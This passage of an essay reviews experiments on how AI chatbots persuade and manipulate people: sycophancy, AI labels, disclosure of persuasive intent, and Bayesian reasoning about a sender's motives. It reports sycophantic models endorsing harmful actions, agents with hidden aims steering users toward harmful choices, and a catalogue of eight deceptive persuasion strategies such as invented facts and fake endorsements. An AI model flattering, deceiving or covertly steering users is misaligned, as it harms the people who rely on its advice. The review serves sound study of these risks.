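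The result is a strong objection to the discomfort test. The model contradicted something people believed, sometimes very firmly, and many of them ended up with more accurate beliefs. This doesn't show that dissonance caused the change, since some participants may have learned facts they hadn't known. A 2025 follow-up by Esther Boissin and colleagues found that such conversations also reduce conspiracy beliefs when people think the chatbot is human.

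Wardle and colleagues looked at the people who were not convinced. Some only reported that they hadn't changed their minds. Others were angry, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Several accused the chatbot of human failings such as gullibility, with one telling it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." There was also some version of the claim that liberals program all chatbots.

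In Festinger's terms, these people dismissed the source. Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversation may have strengthened these people's beliefs, or that they will now distrust chatbots on other subjects. Wardle and colleagues don't show that either happened, and they acknowledge that researchers dispute how often corrections backfire. But some people could have come out worse despite an average fall of 20%, so a well-meaning experimenter has a reason to check.

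Their broader criticism is that an experiment of this kind can't control its treatment. Each conversation depends on what the participant says and on choices the model makes for reasons nobody can see, so two people in the same group may have very different experiences. This makes it hard to say why the conversations worked, though it doesn't undermine the finding that they reduced belief on average. To find out whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone, a reader would have to go through the transcripts one at a time.

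Wardle and colleagues also want an independent board to consider whether researchers should try to persuade people on a given topic at all. That seems most useful where the facts are in dispute. If a conspiracy theory is plainly false, correcting it is probably good for the person who believes it. But the same instructions, with a different belief filled in, would make the model argue someone out of a true belief. The recipient might be just as uncomfortable and just as likely to change their mind.

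### Chatbots that agree too much

Flattery is the opposite case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied sycophantic AI systems, which agree with or praise their users too readily. They found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or otherwise harming someone.

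They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who dealt with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

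Dissonance theory offers a plausible explanation. Someone who thinks of himself as a good friend and has just shouted at a friend has two conflicting cognitions. He can ease the discomfort by apologising or by deciding that the friend deserved it. A chatbot that takes his side gives him a justification, which removes the discomfort that might have led him to apologise. The experimental results could occur even if this explanation is wrong, though, because people may also take a chatbot's agreement as evidence that they behaved well.

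These results are the strongest support for the agreement test. People could not rely on their own reactions to protect them, because they liked and trusted the answers that made them less willing to apologise. A developer who measures quality by asking users which answer they prefer could therefore make a model more flattering without intending to. This would be a case of indifference rather than malice, since nobody involved wishes the user harm.

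The experiments are limited because they measured only what people said they were willing to do, and some who said they wouldn't apologise may have done so later. Sometimes, too, the user is in the right. A woman who blames herself for a crash that another driver caused needs to hear that it wasn't her fault. This reassurance is true, even though it relieves her discomfort just as flattery would.

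Agreement can also be useful to someone with something to sell. A chatbot that seems to understand its user is well placed to serve the kind of hidden incentive that Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, because the user has less reason to check its advice. The user can therefore infer very little from a warm tone about whose interests the advice serves.

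### Labels that raise doubts

An honest message can cause discomfort without anyone trying to change the recipient's mind. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the labels that platforms attach to videos made with AI. In their first experiment, 371 people watched three short videos in a simulated feed from the Chinese site Bilibili. Some saw no label, some saw "Content generated by AI", and others saw "Suspected AI, please verify".

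The vague label produced the strongest intention to avoid similar content, averaging 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.67 for the clear label and 3.37 for no label. The difference between the clear label and no label was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 389 people and a feed modelled on TikTok, also found much more avoidance with the vague label than with no label.

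Gong and colleagues attribute much of this to dissonance. A video looks real, the platform hints that it may not be, and the viewer can't find out which is true without effort. Scrolling away ends the conflict at once. In the first experiment, they traced 0.44 points of the vague label's effect to dissonance, and 0.20 points of the clear label's. Their figures imply that the vague label raised dissonance by about 0.7 points on the same kind of scale, and the clear label by about 0.3.

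The researchers measured dissonance broadly. They asked people whether the label or source made them uncomfortable, whether they felt confused, and whether the video made them question their beliefs about what is authentic, so someone who was only confused could score highly. People also answered these questions in the same sitting as the ones about avoidance, so those who disliked the videos may have given negative answers to both. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the vague label clearly increased the wish to avoid such videos, but it is less certain that dissonance was the reason.

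Either way, the study is a problem for both tests. A platform that honestly doesn't know whether a video is real doesn't manipulate viewers by admitting it, however uncomfortable they feel. But the discomfort made viewers want to leave. It didn't lead them to examine the video more carefully, as a supporter of the agreement test might have hoped. A developer who wants people to think about a warning probably has to make it clear enough for them to act on.

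### What would make discomfort or relief unfair

In all these cases, whether the recipient feels dissonance or consonance matters less than what caused it. Evidence against a conspiracy theory should unsettle a believer, but a false report of a child in danger should not unsettle a mother. Reassurance should comfort the woman who did nothing wrong, but not the man who owes his friend an apology. So we still have to ask whether the claims are true and the feelings suit the facts, as people who judge manipulation by its effect on reasoning already do.

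Dissonance theory is still useful because it draws attention to the ways a recipient can relieve the discomfort a message causes. There are usually several, and a persuader can try to close off all but one. An honest adviser might tell an investor that her savings are losing value, then go through her options, including doing nothing, and let her decide. A salesman might cause the same worry with the same fact, but pressure her into one choice by claiming that only his fund can save her, and only if she signs today.

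### The four versions again

Version A probably causes Martin some dissonance, since evidence for a programme that helps people stop reminds him why they want to stop. But he asked about the programme, so the message fits something he already wants, and most supporters of the discomfort test would call it persuasion. It also counts as persuasion under the agreement test, because it mentions the price and the relapses, which he doesn't want to hear about.

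Version B gets the same verdict, but for a poor reason. Martin doesn't know about the commission, so it cannot affect how he feels while he reads. Neither test can detect a secret that the recipient never learns. If Martin found out later, he might feel dissonance between his trust in the chatbot and the discovery that somebody was paid for the advice. He might also decide that the commission doesn't matter, particularly if he has already spent the £200.

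Version C is manipulation according to the discomfort test, because it makes Martin feel like a bad father and leaves joining the programme as the obvious way to stop feeling like one. It passes the agreement test because it is so unflattering, but that is a weakness of the test, since the chatbot may have invented the detail about his daughter lying awake. The charity also could not have counted on the result. Another father might have started smoking in the garden, or closed the app and told himself that a computer knows nothing about his family.

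Version D passes the discomfort test, which is the worst error in either test. The message agrees with Martin, asks nothing of him and leaves him feeling better. The agreement test does flag it, and the theory explains how the message works. "I can stop whenever I like" is the kind of justification that lets a smoker live with what he knows. But agreement alone doesn't make the message manipulative. If Martin had already thrown away his cigarettes, a friend who told him that he could do it would also agree with him and make him feel better, but would be helping him to stop.

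## How the perceived intent of an AI system changes its effect

Version D comforts Martin only because he doesn't know who is behind it. If he learned that a cigarette seller had written the chatbot's instructions, he would probably stop believing the message, even though its wording was the same. People's beliefs about a sender's intent can change a message's effect, and to some extent they should.

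### What a recommendation is worth

Suppose Martin thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme is worth its price, and a chatbot then recommends it. How far he should change his mind depends on how likely the chatbot would have been to recommend the programme if it were not worth its price.

Say that a benevolent adviser recommends the programme with probability 0.9 if it is worth the price and 0.2 if it isn't, since well-meaning advisers also make mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

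(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

Martin's belief should rise from 50% to 82%. A deployer who wants the commission would recommend the programme whether or not it was good, so both probabilities are 1. In that case the formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), and Martin's belief should stay at 50%.

Usually he can't tell which kind of sender he has. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he should expect a recommendation with probability 0.95 if the programme is good (the average of 0.9 and 1) and 0.6 if it is bad (the average of 0.2 and 1). A recommendation should then raise his belief that the programme is good to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6), or 61%.

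That is less than 66%, the point halfway between 50% and 82%, because the recommendation also gives Martin evidence about the sender. Someone who always recommends the programme is more likely to have sent a recommendation than someone who sometimes advises against it, so the chance that the adviser is benevolent falls from 50% to about 35%. Milder suspicion also weakens the effect of the recommendation. If Martin were 90% sure that the adviser was benevolent, his belief should rise only to 76%.

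The sender's benevolence matters in this calculation only to the extent that it makes the advice depend on the facts. A recommendation from a brusque adviser who would have told Martin if the programme were bad deserves the full 82% confidence. A recommendation from a loving aunt who recommends every remedy she hears of deserves only 50%.

### Arguments a reader can check

All this assumes that Martin has to take the sender's word. Suppose the chatbot instead points him to a published trial of the programme, and he reads it. The trial's findings don't depend on who sent him the link. If a good programme would have a 90% chance of doing well in a trial and a bad one a 20% chance, a good result should raise his belief that the programme is good to 82%, even if the link came from a salesman.

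But the salesman may have had several trials to choose from. If there were five, a bad programme would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of doing well in at least one, and a good programme would almost certainly do so. If the salesman shows Martin one favourable trial and hides the others, Martin's belief that the programme is good should therefore rise only to about 60%. Martin should discount an argument he can check less than a bare recommendation, but he should still discount it somewhat if the sender selected the evidence.

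There is some evidence that people respond roughly this way. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review for clinicians, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. Strong arguments partly offset this effect.

### Telling people what a chatbot is for

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested what happens when people learn a chatbot's purpose. They ran a preregistered experiment with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026, a week before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began requiring that chatbot users be told they are dealing with AI.

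Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the policy again. The researchers took 60 policies from the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, favouring those on which chatbots had changed people's minds most. Participants all knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

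One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" label, stating that they would be talking to a chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. A third group saw the same card with added text. It stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it was not supposed to admit this, and it included the instructions themselves. This group's banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot was not told which group a participant was in, so it could not adapt.

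The first row of the table gives the average change in support for the policy. The other figures come from the researchers' statistical models and apply to someone who started out neutral.

| | No label | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0 to 100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| "Tried to manipulate me" (1 to 7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
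| Argued back in their heads (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Found the campaign's approach acceptable (1 to 7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |

The AI label made no practical difference to persuasion. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they probably learned nothing from it, because 98% of participants without a label also knew that they were talking to an AI. Of those without a label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

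Disclosing the intent cut the persuasive effect roughly in half. The adjusted difference from the group with only the AI label was 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. Participants who were told the intent also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, and argued back more. About 15.5% openly disagreed in the chat, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no label.

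They did not become significantly angrier, though, and they didn't leave early. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label (3.4 against 3.0). This looks more like the coping that Friestad and Wright describe in people who recognise a persuasion attempt than like angry reactance.

The result also fits the Bayesian example. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy no matter what, and to strengthen the views of people who already agreed. Anyone who read those instructions knew that it would have argued for the policy even if the policy was bad. False claims can't explain much of the fall in the effect, because an automated check rated about 96% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate. A sensible reader could still suspect that the chatbot had left out facts on the other side. It also makes sense that some of the effect remained, since accurate facts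 are worth something even from a one-sided source. Nobody knows how far each participant ought to have moved, so it is impossible to say whether a cut of half was too large or too small.

### How far the result goes

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to keep the aim secret all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, and a message that said only "this chatbot is meant to persuade you" might have a much smaller effect.

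The researchers tested one model with one style of persuasion, on policies they chose because people were persuadable about them. They also note that people may get used to such warnings and stop reacting to them. Participants answered the questions about arguing back after rating the policy a second time, so their answers can't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift. Participants also had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas someone who gets an unwanted campaign message can ignore it.

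The true effect could be larger, because only 79.1% of the people who saw the full disclosure remembered it correctly, and the estimated effect among those who took it in is 8.6 points. It could also be smaller, because some participants may have reported less change than they felt to avoid admitting that they had fallen for something they were warned about.

Even when shown the chatbot's instructions, participants on average slightly disagreed that it had tried to manipulate them (3.23 on a scale with a midpoint of 4). Many people therefore seem to accept open persuasion as fair, or at least as normal for a campaign.

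### Honest persuaders pay as well

Disclosure also hurt the campaign. People who knew the chatbot's intent supported stronger penalties, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, for organisations that use such methods. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry about what this means for governments and others who might use chatbots to inform the public.

Versions A and B of Martin's message contain the same evidence, but he learns who profits only from version A. If Martin discounts what he knows to be advertising, version A will persuade him less than version B. A company that discloses that it profits then loses customers to one that doesn't, unless someone makes both disclose. A deployer could also state a false purpose, so the researchers want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

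The disclosure did not indicate whether the campaign was well-intentioned. A charity or a tobacco company could have run a chatbot with those instructions, and participants had to guess which sort of organisation it was. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that knowing about persuasive intent matters, but it provides no evidence about benevolence.

### Warnings that a chatbot is on the other side

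Political bias is closer to ill will. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. Participants discussed the belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

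Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards sources that opposed their politics. In a stronger version of the message, they also read about the possible politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a picture of him with a politician from the opposing party: Donald Trump for Democrats and Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which is 28% less than with no warning (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief firmly, 22.1% completely reversed their view after the stronger warning, compared with 34.4% of those who read no warning.

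Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a warning about bias in no particular direction. People therefore seem to have reacted to the idea that the chatbot was against their side, not just to the idea that it had flaws. They also wrote more and argued more, much as participants in the British experiment did when they learned the chatbot's intent. They showed little sign of simply dismissing the chatbot.

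Here, though, wariness left people worse informed, because the chatbot was trying to correct a mistaken belief and those who distrusted it held on to more of that belief. The Bayesian discount helps people only if their suspicions are roughly right, and a politician can reduce a truthful chatbot's influence just by accusing it of bias. But even after the stronger warning, people still changed their minds about three-quarters as much as they would have without it.

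### Labels that name only the machine

Labeling a written message seems to have as little effect as labeling a chatbot. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument, written by GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no author.

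The arguments increased support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Participants who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who believed a human expert wrote the message, and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though nearly everybody believed the label they saw. The labels also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

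This null result doesn't rule out a real effect. Compared with a human byline, the AI label could still have reduced the message's effect by almost three points, or nearly a third. Older participants did respond about three points less to the message with the AI label than with the human one. But most proposed labelling laws would leave human-written messages unlabelled, so Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with unlabelled messages more relevant, and there the difference was close to zero.

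They suggest that the messages remained persuasive because they relied on logic and evidence, which people find credible whoever supplies it. A personal story would probably lose more of its effect. If someone writes that she smoked for twenty years and then stopped, her experience is the only evidence, and that evidence disappears when the reader learns that a machine wrote the message.

*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports an experiment in which people with false or unsupported political beliefs talked to GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes. The researchers described GPT-4o to them as a human expert, as ChatGPT or as a layperson. 29% of participants reversed their position. Believing they were talking to a human expert made participants change their views more, but believing they were talking to ChatGPT did not, so the persuasion did not depend on any special trust in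 AI.

People's ratings of a message can be a misleading guide to how much it persuades them. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites work by Karinshak and colleagues on pro-vaccination messages. Readers rated AI-written messages above real ones from the CDC, the American public health agency, when they didn't know the sources, but preferred the CDC's messages and trusted the AI's less when they did. These are judgements of quality, which Gallegos and colleagues note don't necessarily match how much a message changes people's minds. Someone can think less of a message because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded by its facts.

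### Is a machine more neutral than a person?

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports a case in which crediting a message to AI helps, whereas the AI labels discussed so far looked harmless at best. In four preregistered studies with 2,116 people (2,061 in the published version, *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*), participants read an argument against their own position. Everyone in a study read the same argument, but the researchers credited it to an AI for some and to a human source for others.

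Two of the studies were about universal healthcare. One compared ChatGPT with another participant, and the other compared it with an expert. The table shows how participants rated each source, where a higher number means more of the quality.

| | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
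| Intent to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

All the differences were significant, and the largest was in how much persuasive intent people saw in ChatGPT compared with the expert. In a third study, on vaccination, people were more open to an opposing message from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, than to the same message from a social media influencer. They were also more willing to share it and to look for more information. In the fourth study, on gun control, people who thought an argument came from an AI model felt warmer towards their political opponents than people who thought it came from an advocacy group (40.5 versus 36.0 on a feeling thermometer).

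*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) quotes Tormala's explanation that people believe AI has "no persuasive intent". Lu suggests that social media companies acting in good faith could attribute balanced information to AI so that users would read it less defensively. Tormala adds that the same openness could help misinformation spread, because the studies didn't depend on whether the messages were accurate.

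That caution deserves more weight than the suggestion. If people assume that a chatbot isn't trying to persuade them, a deployer who wants to persuade them has a good reason to use one. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, participants who saw only the AI label were no more aware of a persuasion attempt than those who saw nothing, although the chatbot had instructions to persuade both groups. Lu and colleagues also mostly measured whether people were open to hearing an argument, rather than whether they accepted it, and describe their evidence of changed attitudes as preliminary.

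### When the human label won

A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) asked people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions either way.

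Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points out of 100 among people who knew they were dealing with an AI, and by 5.9 points more among those who thought they were dealing with a human. It hardly changed in a control group. The researchers had expected the AI label to have the larger effect. They reasoned that people feel less social pressure from a machine, don't worry about losing face in front of it, and use a "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut of assuming that machines are objective.

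Participants thought the AI was less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom and self-image. Statistically, perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 of the 5.9 points, but people rated neutrality after the conversation and may have judged the other side fair because it had convinced them. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those who relied more on the machine heuristic found the chatbot more neutral and changed their minds more. The heuristic therefore seems to exist, but it wasn't strong enough to make a machine look more neutral than a student.

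A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, but had no comparable reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. People who doubt what they are told about a conversation partner may also doubt what the partner tells them, so removing them from only one group could have made the human label seem more persuasive than it was. Those excluded did not differ noticeably from the rest in age, education or initial belief, which is reassuring, but none of these measures gullibility.

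The result also conflicts with the similar earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, in which it made no difference whether people thought the chatbot was human. Ballot and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which has been tested. People may care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and attitudes to chatbots may have worsened between the two experiments as users met more errors and bad press.

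### Warmth, competence and benevolence

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that a friendly chatbot was less persuasive than a neutral one, the opposite of what we would expect if people are more easily persuaded by someone who seems to mean well. The experiment gave 407 people in Britain a fictional scenario in which the city of Harborview plans a flood barrier and a group of experts recommends setting money aside for its risks. Participants said whether they approved the budget and how confident they were in the experts. They then questioned an assistant, built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts were exaggerating.

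The assistant always used the same prepared arguments but delivered them in four ways, combining a neutral or warm tone with plain or personalized explanations. The warm tone included greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". The personalized explanations related the arguments to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The neutral assistant with plain explanations reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone or tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but one with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have signalled an intent to persuade. They didn't test this, though it would fit the British disclosure experiment. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant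 when the researchers controlled for length and readability.

Participants who trusted the assistant's competence moved further from the experts, while those who trusted it emotionally moved less. Neither warmth nor tailoring measurably changed either kind of trust, so trust can't explain why the plain assistant did best.

The assistant's style hardly affected what people decided. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they got. The arguments, or simply hearing the other side last, seem to have mattered far more than the style. But no real floods or money were at stake, and a person choosing a treatment for an illness might care more about kindness.

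In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) measured perceived benevolence directly. They had 360 people talk for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity, then decide how much of an imaginary €10 to donate. The chatbot had eight versions, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational.

People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, but tended to donate more to them. The difference in donations was very small and on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the amount raised did not differ significantly across the eight versions. These results show little more than that a chatbot people trust less does not necessarily raise less.

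Individuals who trusted the chatbot more did donate more, by €0.97 for each extra point of trust. Each extra point of perceived competence went with €0.92 more. Perceived benevolence had no significant effect of its own. That may be because people who think a chatbot means well also tend to trust it, so the two effects are hard to separate in a statistical model that includes both. Participants gave these ratings after deciding on the donation, so the decision may have influenced the ratings.

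Genç and colleagues warn that gloomy language could exploit people by putting them in a bad mood that makes them comply. Pessimistic chatbots did lower people's mood a lot. But in the same data, people in a better mood gave more, so a bad mood at best partly explains the extra donations.

### Pictures that people suspect

Charities also use AI to make pictures, and suspicion of those pictures may lose them support. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) ran three experiments with 2,580 Americans. Realistic AI images of flooded or burning cities made people more afraid, sad and guilty, which was associated with a greater willingness to make sacrifices for the climate. The images also made people feel that someone was pushing them, which was associated with less willingness, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

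In the last experiment, with 1,494 people, some participants read only an appeal for climate action. Others saw it with a realistic image, and a third group saw the image with a label saying that AI had created it. The researchers asked those who saw the unlabelled image what they thought it was. Average willingness to make sacrifices, from 1 to 7, was:

- 4.9 among those who took the image for a photograph
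- 4.8 among those who saw only the text
- 4.6 among those who saw the image labelled as AI-made
- 4.3 among those who saw no label but suspected AI or weren't sure

Both the suspicion and the label were associated with lower trust in the sender and a stronger feeling of pressure. Bünzli and Eppler compare this reaction to how people respond when they discover undisclosed advertising, and conclude that a label is less damaging than an unlabeled image that people recognize as AI-generated.

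This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned the label, but not suspicion, and the labelled image did not do significantly worse than the text alone. People who distrust climate campaigns may be quicker to think that a picture of a drowned city is fake, and they would be less willing to make sacrifices whatever they saw. Their existing attitudes may therefore explain the lowest score as much as any effect of suspicion does.

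### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by what participants learned that they hadn't already assumed. Labeling a chatbot as a chatbot adds almost nothing to what the person chatting with it already assumes. That person does learn a lot from a card showing the chatbot's instructions, because a chatbot answering questions looks the same whether or not someone has told it to take sides.

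The effect of calling the writer an AI also depends on the human it is compared with. The label helps when the alternative is an advocacy group, which people expect to push its cause, and hurts when the alternative is a student with nothing to gain. In both cases, people seem to prefer the source they think has less of an agenda. This would also explain Tomaino's finding that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, if they see it as a source of information rather than an opponent.

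But this explanation doesn't fit every result. In the healthcare study by Lu and colleagues, the human source was just another participant, with no more of an agenda than a student, and people still thought ChatGPT was less biased. The explanation also doesn't show why Boissin and colleagues found no difference where Ballot and colleagues found a large one. If opinion of chatbots is getting worse, both results could have been right when the studies were run, and today's studies of labels will go out of date quickly. Repeating the same experiment every year would settle this better than further comparisons of old studies.

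The Bayesian example is also limited to beliefs about facts. In Version C, the charity asks Martin to act on a feeling about his daughter, and he may feel just as guilty if he knows exactly why the charity wrote the message. That could be why distrust does not reliably reduce donations. Judging by the climate images, people do sometimes resist emotional appeals when they notice the pressure, so knowing the intent probably also protects them somewhat against guilt, though perhaps less than against one-sided facts.

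None of these experiments varied benevolence on its own. A researcher could do so by telling everyone that a chatbot is meant to persuade them, then telling half that it works for a charity and half that it earns a commission. If the arguments were identical, any difference between the groups would come from what people believed about the sender's motive. There is little evidence so far that people respond to a chatbot's apparent goodwill, as distinct from its apparent neutrality or competence.

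## Whether people can tell manipulative AI messages from benevolent ones

People could protect themselves from manipulation by trusting their impressions if only well-meaning chatbots seemed well-meaning. To test this, researchers need to have some participants use a benevolent system and others a manipulative one, and compare their impressions. Most experiments leave out the benevolent system, so they can measure how often manipulation works but not whether honest advice would have seemed different.

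### Good and bad advisers

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three AI agents about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each participant worked through three invented scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying products that did not exist and responding to emotional problems with self-blame.

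A neutral agent tried to benefit the user. A second agent had the hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option. The third also had a hidden aim, along with a set of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Cases where people switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
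| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Cases where people switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on purchases, which does not change the picture.)

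For purchases, the manipulative agents got significantly lower helpfulness ratings (P = 0.04), and significantly more people noticed a hidden motive. For emotional problems, neither difference was significant. Sabour and colleagues describe the ratings as comparable and conclude that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, which is slightly too strong for purchases. Still, at least about four in five people found the manipulative agents helpful with purchases, even though those agents talked them into a harmful choice about 60% of the time.

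Few people suspected the agent of a hidden motive when they talked to it about purchases, but those who did were right, and none of them had talked to the neutral agent. More people may have had doubts without mentioning them, since the researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives.

Adding tactics did not lead to more harmful choices, but it may have made the agent easier to recognize as manipulative. The share of people who recognized it rose from 13.2% to 28.9%, but with about 40 people in each group, that is a difference of roughly six people and could be chance. The tactics were mostly pleasant. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8% of the agent's replies tried to make the user feel good and 5.1% used guilt, so someone watching for guilt trips would have missed most of what the agent was doing. People similarly trust chatbots that flatter them.

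### Doubting the details, believing the story

People sometimes notice that part of a message is false and are persuaded anyway. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, analysed 3,360 deceptive messages from Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models and sorted what they found into eight strategies:

- **Information manipulation:** inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly
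- **Uncertainty exploitation:** keeping a claim vague and challenging others to disprove it
- **Authority misuse:** inventing endorsements or misquoting experts
- **Topic manipulation:** attacking a distorted version of the other side's view, or the people who hold it
- **Logical fallacies:** drawing a conclusion that the premises do not support
- **Emotional manipulation:** using feelings such as compassion or fear in place of reasons
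- **Appeals to social norms:** arguing that something is right because most people accept it
- **Manipulative framing:** choosing loaded words and metaphors

Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote new messages for an experiment with 602 people. Eight groups each read messages that used one strategy, a ninth read messages that combined three, and a control group read factual arguments. Everyone read messages on ten topics where opinion was not very polarised, such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars. Half of the messages supported the reader's existing view and half opposed it.

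Information manipulation moved readers in the intended direction 69.7% of the time when the message opposed their view and 35.2% of the time when the message supported their view. For uncertainty exploitation, the figures were 57.3% and 28.2%. The gaps were smaller for authority misuse (39.7% and 27.0%) and topic manipulation (39.0% and 27.3%).

Someone who already answers 6 out of 7 has little room to agree more, and people who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people are more careful with messages they agree with. Comparing the deceptive messages with the factual ones avoids both problems. Yeo and colleagues found that when messages opposed the reader's view, only two of the eight strategies, information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation, changed opinions significantly more than honest arguments did.

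Readers who knew little about a topic were most vulnerable to these two strategies. People who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more easily swayed by topic manipulation and framing. People who thought a topic was unimportant were more easily swayed by emotional manipulation and framing.

General trust in AI made no significant difference (p = 0.106). Yeo and colleagues measured this trust with questions based on ability, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. So people who doubted that AI means well were not measurably safer from deception than those who believed it does.

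When participants explained why they had changed their minds, 52.8% said the message felt like logical reasoning and 49.1% said it gave them a new perspective. One would expect people to give these reasons for accepting an honest argument.

Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but found the situation believable without the numbers. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning petrol cars, yet moved from strongly opposing the ban to being neutral. Both readers dismissed the suspect figures but kept the conclusion. They should probably have trusted the rest of the message less, since a writer who invents one figure may well have invented others.

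### The same claim in different words

Repetition can also reveal manipulation. When hundreds of accounts post an identical message, readers may guess that somebody is organising them. A language model can remove this clue by rewording each post.

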